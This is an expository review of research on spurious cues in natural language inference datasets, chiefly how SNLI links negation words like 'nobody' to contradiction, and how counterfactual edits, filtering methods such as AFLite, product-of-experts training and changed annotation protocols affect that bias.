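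Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on counterfactual examples improves performance on other text. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 original examples alone, on the full collection of originals and counterfactual examples, and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, then measured accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding the counterfactual examples to the originals improved accuracy, but the full collection did no better than the same number of ordinary examples.

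One likely reason is that edited sentences repeat most of the original wording. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the counterfactual collection, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. They conclude that if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend counterfactual pairs for testing.

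Models trained on the counterfactual collection also did worse on the negation stress test from Naik and colleagues than models trained on either of the other two sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits may have strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. That explanation is uncertain, because the phrase that the test adds mostly pushed models towards "neutral".

These results are stronger evidence against general-purpose edits than against edits aimed at negation. A random sample of 8,300 SNLI pairs contains only about 160 with "no", "not" or "n't", and the workers were not told to focus on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could guide workers towards particular cues.

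### Premises rewritten by a language model

Román Jaimes targeted the 20 two-word phrases most strongly linked to each label, including several negation phrases for contradiction. For SNLI pairs containing these phrases, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed as little of the premise as possible to make a different label correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the new premise has them jumping on a trampoline "inside", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Román Jaimes kept only the results that two language models both accepted.

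Román Jaimes continued training an ELECTRA-Small model on a combination of 14,631 new training pairs, their 14,631 originals and 29,262 random SNLI pairs, drawing a new random sample for each of three passes. A second version left out the random pairs.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited test set | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and rewrites | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
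| Then originals, rewrites and random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The last column, consistency, is the share of cases in which the model correctly labels a hypothesis with both its original premise and its new one. Consistency rose by 17.5 points, and mixing in ordinary SNLI pairs kept the loss of SNLI accuracy to one point. Dasgupta and colleagues had also needed ordinary pairs to protect SNLI accuracy.

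The original model got both versions right in 63.5% of the 468 cases. Its overall accuracy was 81.6%, so it must have got exactly one version right in 36.2% of cases and neither right in 0.3%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got both wrong about ten times as often. A model that relied on the hypothesis and repeated its answer when the premise changed would produce this pattern, because the two versions never have the same label.

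The improvement may not carry over to pairs from other sources, because the training and test pairs were made in the same way. The same language model rewrote the premises under the same instructions, and the phrases came from the same kind of ranking. ELECTRA-Small could have learned how GPT-5 mini tends to edit captions as well as how to compare sentences. None of the rewritten pairs is neutral, so a model could also improve by predicting neutral less often. Román Jaimes reports no results on other datasets and no separate score for phrases with negation.

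The labels for "nobody" are also open to question. The checking models had instructions to assume that any person, object or animal not mentioned in the new premise was absent from the scene. Under that rule, a caption about a dog swimming in a pool entails that nobody is in the pool. Without it, a reader would choose neutral, since a caption can leave people out. Some of the new entailments with "nobody" may therefore teach a model this convention instead of negation. The negated SNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues would be a more independent test because people labelled them.

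## Experiments that filter or discount easy examples

Most of the balancing methods above start from a known cue, such as a list of negation words. Researchers have also used weak models to find examples that are easy to label from clues of any kind, then deleted those examples or reduced their influence on training. Filtering out the easy examples in SNLI weakens the links between words and labels, but it discards most of the corpus and by itself barely improves accuracy on the Hard subset. Discounting easy examples keeps all the data and raises accuracy on that subset by two or three points. There is little evidence that either approach improves how models handle negation.

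### Deleting a cue can reverse it

The simplest filter is to train only on the Hard examples, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" turns the word into a clue against contradiction.

Deleting the contradictions with "no", "not" or "n't" would reverse the clue, so that these words pointed away from contradiction. Based on the group sizes estimated earlier, the share of contradictions among pairs with these words would fall from 58.4% to zero, well below the one third that would make the words uninformative. On the significance test used for word counts, z for contradiction would go from about 54 to about −46.

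Gururangan and colleagues also pointed out that Easy examples contain things a model needs to learn. For example, the word "animal" is a telltale sign of entailment, but a model still needs to learn that dogs are animals.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, deleted every SNLI training example that a hypothesis-only BERT labelled correctly and trained new models on the rest. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.8% to 71.2%. They then applied a stronger filter, deleting the examples labelled correctly by a classifier that receives both sentences but ignores word order. After this filter, BERT scored 35.8% and ESIM 22.2%. ESIM's score is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had learned to associate superficial clues with the wrong labels. Mislabelled examples may also have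 contributed, since they probably make up a larger share of the data after filtering.

### From SWAG to AFLite

Adversarial filtering works in small steps, with new classifiers trained after each one. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used it to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question has a correct ending, usually the real caption, and three wrong endings written by a language model.

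Machine-written endings can differ from real ones in style, so the language model generated 1,023 candidates for each question. Zellers and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. When the classifiers easily rejected a wrong ending, the researchers replaced it with a harder candidate. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words. After many rounds, their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance, while people still answered 88% of the finished questions correctly. *HellaSwag* (2019), a later dataset, describes the goal as a dataset that stays difficult under any split into training and test data.

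SNLI has no stock of spare hypotheses, so a filter can only delete. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, did this with AFLite, an algorithm that some of them had introduced for another dataset. On SNLI it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training set, then discard that 10%. Use the model to turn each remaining pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
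2. Pick 50,000 pairs at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings, and use it to label all the other pairs. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of its predicted labels that were correct.
4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, or fewer if not enough pairs score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the remaining pairs until the corpus reaches a chosen size or fewer than 10,000 pairs score at least 0.75.

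The table shows an imaginary round with six classifiers. A pair gets no prediction from a classifier that trained on it.

| Hypothesis | Label | Predictions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is singing" | contradiction | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| "The man is sleeping" | contradiction | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "A person is outdoors" | entailment | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| "Nobody is in the pool" | entailment | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |

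AFLite would delete the top two pairs. In the next round, the classifiers train on fewer contradictions with "nobody", so they link the word to that label less strongly. The remaining ones get lower scores, and AFLite stops deleting them once their scores fall below 0.75. This should stop the filter before it reverses the cue. However, SNLI has only about 2,400 contradictions with "nobody", so a single batch of 10,000 deletions could include them all.

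Repeated filtering is more thorough than a single pass. Le Bras and colleagues also used a single model to delete the most predictable examples in one pass, keeping as many pairs as AFLite did. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on that set and 62.6% on the AFLite set.

### What AFLite did to SNLI

AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the development set, then trained and tested models on the filtered data. They also trained models on 92,000 random pairs to measure the effect of having less data. The word-count baseline in the table predicts the label only from the PMI between words and labels.

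| Model | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 pairs | AFLite's 92,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Word-count baseline | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The word-count baseline lost 12.6 points, so single words became less informative overall. Le Bras and colleagues do not count negation by label in the filtered corpus, so it is unclear how much the imbalance in negation shrank. One of the deleted pairs they print is a negated contradiction, in which the premise describes a dog catching a treat and the hypothesis is "The cat is not catching a treat."

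The filter also left many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so a model that always answers "neutral" would now be right more than a third of the time. Part of the remaining 41.9% and 48.5% accuracy may come from this new label mix rather than from clues the filter missed.

For tests on other data, Le Bras and colleagues used a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs. The biggest gains were on HANS, a test set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict entailment. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments.

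| Hypothesis made from | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 pairs | AFLite's 182,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the premise's words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| an unbroken run of words in the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The last of AFLite's three scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. Results on other tests were mixed. Accuracy on the stress tests that add distracting words, such as "and false is not true", went from 73.5% to 72.0%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. AFLite thus reduced reliance on shared words, but there was no improvement on negation in these tests.

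### Doubtful labels and the choice of filtering model

AFLite never deletes a pair that its classifiers usually get wrong. Such a pair may be difficult or mislabeled.

Filtering seems to have concentrated the doubtful labels. Individual annotators disagreed with the gold label on 11.9% of the original examples and 22.2% of the filtered ones. If AFLite kept a sixth of the development set, as it did of the training set, that sixth contains nearly a third of all the disagreements. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filtered set is somewhat harder for people and that AFLite may delete some genuinely easy examples. But AFLite can also remove wrong labels. In a test on artificial data, it removed most of the points whose labels they had flipped.

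Another objection is that a filter built with RoBERTa will be unfair to RoBERTa, because it keeps the examples that are hardest for RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues repeated the filtering with embeddings from ESIM and BERT, so this objection can be tested.

| Model tested | ESIM's filter (138,000 pairs) | BERT's filter (109,000) | RoBERTa's filter (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
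| BERT | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

RoBERTa scored highest on all three sets, including its own, and its filter produced the hardest set for every model. But the model that did the filtering loses extra points on its own set. From the ESIM-filtered set to the BERT-filtered set, BERT's score fell 12.9 points and RoBERTa's fell 7.5. From the BERT-filtered set to the RoBERTa-filtered set, BERT's score fell 4.8 points and RoBERTa's fell 8.8. The extra loss is therefore about four or five points, a small part of RoBERTa's total drop.

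Any test made mostly of examples that similar models get wrong will produce low scores, so it is hard to accept Le Bras and colleagues' claim that the filtered score is a more accurate estimate of performance on the benchmark. The 62.6% score shows that the filter found difficult or doubtful pairs, but it doesn't measure how well RoBERTa would do on ordinary text without clues.

### Dataset cartography

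In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues tracked how a model's predictions changed during training, with the aim of separating difficult examples from mislabelled ones. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability RoBERTa gave to the correct label. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. The numbers below are invented.

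| Type of example | Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Many hard-to-learn examples had bad labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect wrong labels from low confidence, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of 100 pairs and found that 76% of the flagged pairs in it were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. If all 15,000 had survived AFLite, they would make up 16% of the 92,000 pairs it kept, up from 3% of the full training set.

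They then trained new RoBERTa models on different thirds of SNLI and tested them on the ordinary test set and on NLI Diagnostics, a set of handcrafted examples covering logic, word meaning and other skills. The scores are the best of three runs.

| Training data | SNLI test set | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% |
| Hardest third to learn | 91.8% | 62.0% |
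| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% |

Models trained on the ambiguous third of the corpus scored slightly higher on both tests than models trained on the whole corpus. Models trained on the hardest third scored about the same as those trained on the whole corpus, even though that third contains more bad labels. Bad labels therefore seem to be a bigger problem in a filtered test set, where they lower the highest possible score, than in a filtered training set.

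Easy examples can still help models learn. On WinoGrande, a commonsense dataset, models trained only on the most ambiguous 17% of examples did no better than chance, but replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones allowed training to succeed.

Gardner and colleagues balanced the three labels among SNLI's ambiguous examples, then measured the link between words and labels. Far fewer words had a significant link to a label than in a random sample of the same size. The reduction affected both common words with weak links and rare words with strong ones. They do not report what happened to "nobody" or "not".

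### Filtering by word counts

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, filtered SNLI with the z-statistic instead of a model's errors. Their method, z-filtering, builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the 20 features most strongly tied to each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that has one of the features tied to its own label. The features include single words, two-word sequences, sentence length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT.

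If "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects new contradictions that contain the word but still accepts entailments that do. Once the imbalance shrinks enough that other features rank above "nobody", the word drops off the list and the filter accepts contradictions containing it again. This avoids the reversal that Gururangan and colleagues warned about.

Z-filtering kept 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs. A BERT model trained on the filtered pairs scored 84.9% on the ordinary test set, compared with 90.5% for one trained on the full corpus. On the Hard subset, the two models scored 80.5% and 80.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

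To replace the lost data, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator, to write new pairs without the telltale features. They ran these through the same filter and added those that passed to the 127,000, for a total of 928,000 pairs. BERT's accuracy rose to 82.8% on the Hard subset and recovered to 88.1% on the ordinary test set.

In the original SNLI, "nobody" has a z of 68.4 for contradiction. This exactly matches the z for 2,368 contradictions among 2,381 uses, which supports that count over Proebsting and Poliak's lower figure of 93%. In the new dataset, no feature had a z above 17.5, and the highest for contradiction was 17.0, for "nothing". At most about half the uses of "nobody" are now in contradictions if the word is still as frequent as before, but the share could be considerably higher if it has become much rarer, because z also depends on the number of uses.

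Wu and colleagues filtered generated pairs with a RoBERTa model trained on the original SNLI, keeping only those whose label the model predicted with more than 95% confidence. That model has probably learned to associate negation with contradiction, so it may have rejected correct entailments with "nobody", the examples most needed in the corpus.

They also made filtered versions of MultiNLI. BERT models trained on these scored between 69.3% and 70.1% on a group of stress tests that includes the negation phrase, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. Filtering greatly reduced the imbalance in word counts but barely changed the scores on these tests.

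### Products of experts

A product of experts keeps every example but leaves the model little to learn from clues that a simpler model already uses. Researchers first train a hypothesis-only model and freeze it, so that it no longer changes. They then train the main model, which receives both sentences, on the combined prediction of the two:

combined = softmax( log p + log b )

Here p and b are the probabilities that the main model and the frozen model, respectively, assign to the three labels. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and softmax rescales the products to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model to reduce the error of the combined prediction, and researchers then use the main model alone at test time.

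The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule multiplied the odds from the premise by the odds from the cue. A product of experts also multiplies odds. The frozen model supplies the cue's odds, so the main model only has to supply the rest.

Suppose the frozen model uses only the word "nobody" and has learned its label frequencies exactly: 2,368 of the 2,381 pairs containing it are contradictions. It gives contradiction a probability of 99.45% and each of the other two labels about 0.27%. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. In ordinary training, each example changes the main model's score for contradiction in proportion to the gap between the correct value (1 for a contradiction, 0 otherwise) and the predicted probability.

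| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each contradiction with "nobody" | 1.10 | 0.005 |
| Penalty for each exception | 1.10 | 5.9 |
| Total push towards contradiction, 2,368 pairs | 1,579 | 13 |
| Total push away from contradiction, 13 pairs | 4 | 13 |
| Net push towards contradiction | 1,574 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the contradictions outweigh the exceptions, and the model soon learns to link "nobody" with contradiction. In the product of experts, the 13 exceptions have as much influence as all the contradictions together, so their opposing effects on that link cancel. As with fixed weights, a large model could memorise the exceptions.

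Using a method with the same mathematical form, He and colleagues tested how well this kind of training works as a clue becomes more reliable. They put a label name, such as "contradiction and", in front of each SNLI hypothesis, and varied how often it was correct across training sets. In the test set, the label name was chosen at random. When it was correct in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained with the discount lost at most about five. When it was correct in every training example, both kinds of model did no better than chance. In SNLI, the phrase "nobody is" is almost as reliable a clue.

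The formula also assumes that, for a given label, the clue is independent of the rest of the input. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) broke this assumption in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* by adding to MultiNLI an artificial clue and a marker of when the clue was unreliable. When the marker indicated that the clue was random, the main model gave the label suggested by the clue a probability of only 22.5%, instead of one third. It had learned to subtract the frozen model's expected mistake, and kept doing so when used alone.

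Negation could cause the same problem, because a model given both sentences can sometimes detect that "nobody" is misleading, for example when the caption describes an empty beach. Clark and colleagues addressed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the frozen model for each example. In the same test, this brought the probability back to 34.5%.

### Results on the Hard subset and other tests

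Wu and colleagues tested a product of experts on SNLI and compared their results with those Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues published in 2020. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also used debiased focal loss, which reduces the penalty on examples that the hypothesis-only model gets right. All the models in the table are based on BERT.

| Training | SNLI test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.3% |
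| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| Product of experts (Wu and colleagues) | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Product of experts on filtered and generated data (Wu and colleagues) | 87.7% | 84.5% |

Discounting improved accuracy on the Hard subset by about two or three points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one. Wu and colleagues found their product of experts very sensitive to its settings and searched 42 combinations, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best result. Their best setting for the Hard subset doubled the frozen model's log-probabilities, which in the "nobody" example leaves a net push of about 13 away from contradiction. This may help on the Hard subset, where the clues point to the wrong label, but it could hurt on text where the word is merely uninformative.

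The gains on HANS are larger, though they concern word overlap. Clark and colleagues did not test on SNLI's Hard subset. They trained BERT on MultiNLI alongside a frozen model that used shared words, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%. Simply giving less weight to examples that the frozen model got right raised accuracy slightly more, to 69.2%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses an ordinary weak model as the frozen one, so nobody has to identify the clues in advance. Wu and colleagues list this method's HANS score as 67.9%, compared with 54.4% for their own ordinary BERT.

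He et al. came closest to testing negation. Their BERT model, trained with a frozen hypothesis-only model, scored 89.8% on SNLI, one point below ordinary training, compared with 71.2% when they deleted the same kind of easy example. They also report F1 scores on the negation stress test. F1 combines the share of a label's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct.

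| Frozen model used in training BERT | Entailment F1 | Neutral F1 | Contradiction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4 | 56.5 | 81.1 |
| hypothesis only | 7.3 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| both sentences, ignoring word order | 17.9 | 55.5 | 81.7 |
| handcrafted features, including "not" and "n't" | 4.3 | 55.5 | 80.6 |

All three frozen models improved scores on entailments, but the scores stayed very low. The added phrase causes errors mostly in ways unrelated to the negation cue, so it is not surprising that the handcrafted model, the only one with a specific negation feature, helped least. The frozen model that ignores word order helped most, but it lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy to 84.7% and ESIM's from 88.0% to 62.3%. It labels 81% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, partly by using valid evidence, so discounting its predictions also makes the main model less likely to learn useful information.

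Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives each training example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model is right. Despite the paper's title, this is not a product of experts. The hypothesis "Nobody is singing" would get the same weight whether it was labeled entailment or contradiction, so the weights cannot even out the labels for that sentence. Mathew reports that an ELECTRA-Small model's SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

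The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret, because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. A perfect main model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model was right, so the target agreement rate is unclear. Mathew describes one setting as optimal based on an experiment labeled "simulated" in the paper. These results are too weak to show that the method reduces reliance on clues.

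### Adversarial training

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues tried to remove the clues from a model's internal representation of the hypothesis rather than discount them. They added a hypothesis-only classifier to InferSent and trained it to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. They also tried replacing some premises with random ones and training the encoder to make the original label harder to predict from the mismatched pair.

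With the added classifier, InferSent trained on SNLI beat the ordinary version on 9 of 12 other test sets, usually by less than two points. But on SNLI's Hard subset, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, and with random premises it fell to 55.6%. Wu and colleagues list a later version with several adversarial classifiers at 67.4%, still below the ordinary version.

The random-premise method's largest gains probably do not reflect better inference. Accuracy on SICK rose from 25.6% to 56.8%, almost exactly what a model would score by always answering "neutral". Accuracy on another dataset rose by 17 points, but the same model lost 50 points on SNLI, which would leave it near chance. Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings separately for each dataset, so they could have picked a model that happened to give that dataset's most common answer.

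A companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), concludes only that these techniques "may help" models show fewer such biases. He et al. object more generally to removing clues from a model's representations, because the same words in a text often carry both the clue and the meaning. An encoder that hid every trace of "nobody" from the classifier would also hide it from the part of the network that compares the hypothesis with the premise.

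## Experiments on how hypotheses are written

Filtering and discounting deal with clues already in a corpus. Other researchers have changed how people write hypotheses, to find out where the clues come from and whether a different task would prevent them. The link between negation and contradiction recurs when people are asked to write false sentences, even though SNLI's instructions never suggested using negation. It largely disappears when people edit existing text or label pairs of sentences that were not written for the task. In direct comparisons, however, hypotheses with fewer clues have not made better training data.

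### Did the instructions prime the workers?

Gururangan and colleagues conjectured that the sample captions in SNLI's instructions primed workers to write similar ones. The samples do resemble the artifacts in the corpus. The entailed caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral caption includes a purpose.

The resemblance is weak evidence, because people describing photos would use many of these words anyway. A proper test would give two groups of workers the same captions but different samples, and Gururangan and colleagues did not run one.

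Copying may affect the other labels, but it can't explain the negation cue, because none of the samples contains negation. The cue also appears in MultiNLI, which used different workers and texts. There, "outdoors" and "animal" are no longer among the top five words for entailment, but "never", "no", "nothing" and "none" are all in the top five for contradiction. Haste is a more likely cause. A worker who needs a false sentence can write one quickly by negating the premise, so a task that makes negation less convenient or less profitable should weaken the cue.

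### Editing instead of writing

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared five versions of the writing task. A pool of 19 professional annotators worked from Wikipedia premises and produced 8,500 training examples with each version. In the baseline, annotators wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, as in MultiNLI. The second version replaced the one-sentence premise with a paragraph. In two others, the boxes already contained text for annotators to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia.

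The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on new examples of the same kind, with and without the premise. The last column is the model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight other language tasks, after training first on the NLI examples and then on each task.

| Version | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
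| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Editing the premise removed most of a hypothesis-only classifier's advantage over guessing, while the accuracy of a classifier given both sentences fell by only two points. Noisy labels would have lowered both scores, so they can't explain the difference.

Negation followed the same pattern. In the baseline, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. With paragraphs as premises, the word was much rarer and the link was weaker (49 of 67 uses). When annotators edited the premise, no negation word was among the four most predictive words. This is a little surprising, since inserting "not" is one of the easiest edits. One possible reason is that any negation already in the premise is copied into all three boxes, which spreads it across the labels. Annotators also swapped single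 words, as in one contradiction that changed "promote" to "demote".

Editing a similar sentence worked less well than the table suggests. A classifier trained on the resulting hypotheses labelled 50.7% of MultiNLI's hypotheses correctly, nearly as many as one trained on the baseline (52.2%). It had therefore still learned clues common to both corpora. Two of the four most predictive words were "refused" and "hardly", which annotators can use to deny something without "not" or "never".

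In the fifth version, annotators saw two similar premises and had to write one sentence that was true only of the first and one that was false only of the first. This produced no neutral examples. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.9% on the two labels, compared with 62.4% on a two-label MultiNLI sample of the same size. "Never" and "no" were still among the top words for contradiction. The SuperGLUE average was 69.2.

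The annotators' experience may explain some of these differences. Bowman and colleagues ran the versions one after another with overlapping groups of annotators. They gave feedback throughout to discourage repetitive patterns, so people working on the later versions had received more of it.

All four alternatives did worse than the baseline on SuperGLUE. Bowman and colleagues conclude that open-ended writing encourages creativity that is useful in training, and call the artifacts "a tolerable side-effect". This is reasonable if the NLI data is meant to prepare models for other tasks. But SuperGLUE was not designed to measure whether a model mislabels entailments that contain negation, so the negation cue could do more harm than the average scores indicate.

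### Pairing sentences that already exist

Another option is to stop asking workers to write hypotheses. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paired existing sentences automatically and had workers only label the pairs. One method searched news articles or Wikipedia for similar sentences. The other matched Wikipedia sentences in five languages with similar English ones, then machine-translated the non-English sentences into English. For comparison, other workers wrote hypotheses in the usual way.

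Writing a hypothesis cost 30 to 40 cents and labelling a pair cost 15 to 17.5 cents, so the same budget bought about 3,000 written examples or more than 6,000 paired ones. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each dataset's own test set of about 225 pairs.

| Dataset | Top words for contradiction | Share of most common label | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | "never", "no", "any" | 38.1% | 47.8% | 79.4% |
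| Written, Wikipedia | "never", "not", "any" | 35.5% | 32.1% | 74.2% |
| Similar sentences, news | "points", "we", a hyphen | 44.3% | 38.8% | 65.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | "census", "population", "2010" | 45.0% | 44.6% | 64.9% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | "brought", "maintain", "will" | 40.5% | 32.4% | 67.1% |

Negation words top the contradiction list in both written datasets but do not appear in the top three in any of the paired ones. Because the written and paired datasets drew on the same kinds of text, this is some of the clearest evidence that the cue comes from writing a sentence to fit a label.

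The hypothesis-only scores are much less informative. Vania and colleagues warn that their training sets may be too small for this test, and the second row of the table supports this. On all five new test sets, that classifier's score equals the share of contradictions, so it must have answered "contradiction" every time. It had learned nothing from the hypotheses, even though they contained the clues "never" and "not". A low score on a small dataset therefore doesn't show that the hypotheses are free of clues, because the classifier may have failed to learn them.

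The pairing methods also introduced a different clue, word overlap, which a model could use to do well on the paired sentences. In the training pairs made from similar news sentences, entailment pairs shared 46.6% of their distinct words and contradiction pairs shared 21.8%. In the written news data, the figures were 23.5% and 18.4%. Models trained on paired sentences also did worse on average across nine NLI test sets than models trained on written news hypotheses, and Vania and colleagues conclude that writing hypotheses is still the best method known.

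### Linguists who ban words

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, kept the writing task but changed its rules as the data came in. Three groups of 30 to 37 workers wrote hypotheses for sentences from the magazine *Slate* over five week-long rounds, and each group produced about 3,500 examples a round. One group had no special rules. For the other two, five linguists examined each round's results and used PMI to choose five to seven new words to ban under each label. Workers in these two groups could also earn small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. One of the two groups could discuss the work with the linguists in a chatroom.

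Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but less in the two groups with linguists. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The average PMI between words and labels fell steadily in those two groups and rose in the group without linguists.

Banning a word under one label could make it a clue for the others. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting examples could cause the same reversal. In the second round, workers could earn a bonus for using a word under a label where it was still allowed, and those without the chatroom tried to do this 44% of the time. PMI fell, so any reversal was probably mild, perhaps because first-round examples, written before the bans, balanced the later ones.

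The examples written with linguists' involvement were harder for a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI. It scored 87% on the validated examples from the group without linguists, 82% on those from the group with linguists and 84% on those from the group with the chatroom. But models trained on the three datasets did about equally well on text from other sources. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the benefits do not extend beyond the weaknesses the linguists had targeted. At $40 an hour for the linguists' time, the method raised the cost per example by 31%. Adding the chatroom brought the increase to 58% and had no measurable benefit.

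Parrish and colleagues also describe OCNLI, an earlier Chinese dataset whose creators told writers about known biases. Encouraging the writers to avoid negation in contradictions, among other constraints, made the dataset harder.

### Writing to fool a model

A ban works only on clues that someone has noticed. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, instead paid workers extra for examples that a current model got wrong. Each round worked as follows:

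1. A worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model predicted a label, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each one.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, with a third to settle disagreements.
5. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started another round.

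The first model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the later rounds, workers wrote against a model chosen at random from a group of RoBERTa models, so that they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. "Nobody is singing" would usually have earned no bonus as a contradiction, because a model that had learned to link "nobody" with contradiction would label it correctly. An entailment containing "nobody" would have been more likely to fool the model and earn the bonus.

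The test sets contain only verified examples that fooled the model, while the training sets also include examples the model got right. All scores in the table are for RoBERTa, and guessing would give 33%.

| Round | Training examples | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only, trained on Adversarial NLI | Both sentences, trained on Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 33.1% | 51.0% | 71.3% |
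| 2 | 45,460 | 29.4% | 42.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 100,459 | 32.2% | 41.5% | 43.0% |

The clues in SNLI and MultiNLI did not help on the new test sets. As with SNLI's Hard subset, this is partly a result of selection, since a hypothesis with a helpful clue was less likely to be misclassified by a model that had learned the clue. But the new hypotheses had their own clues, and a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone did clearly better than chance. In rounds 2 and 3, the test examples were so hard that giving RoBERTa the premise as well as the hypothesis improved its accuracy by less than two points.

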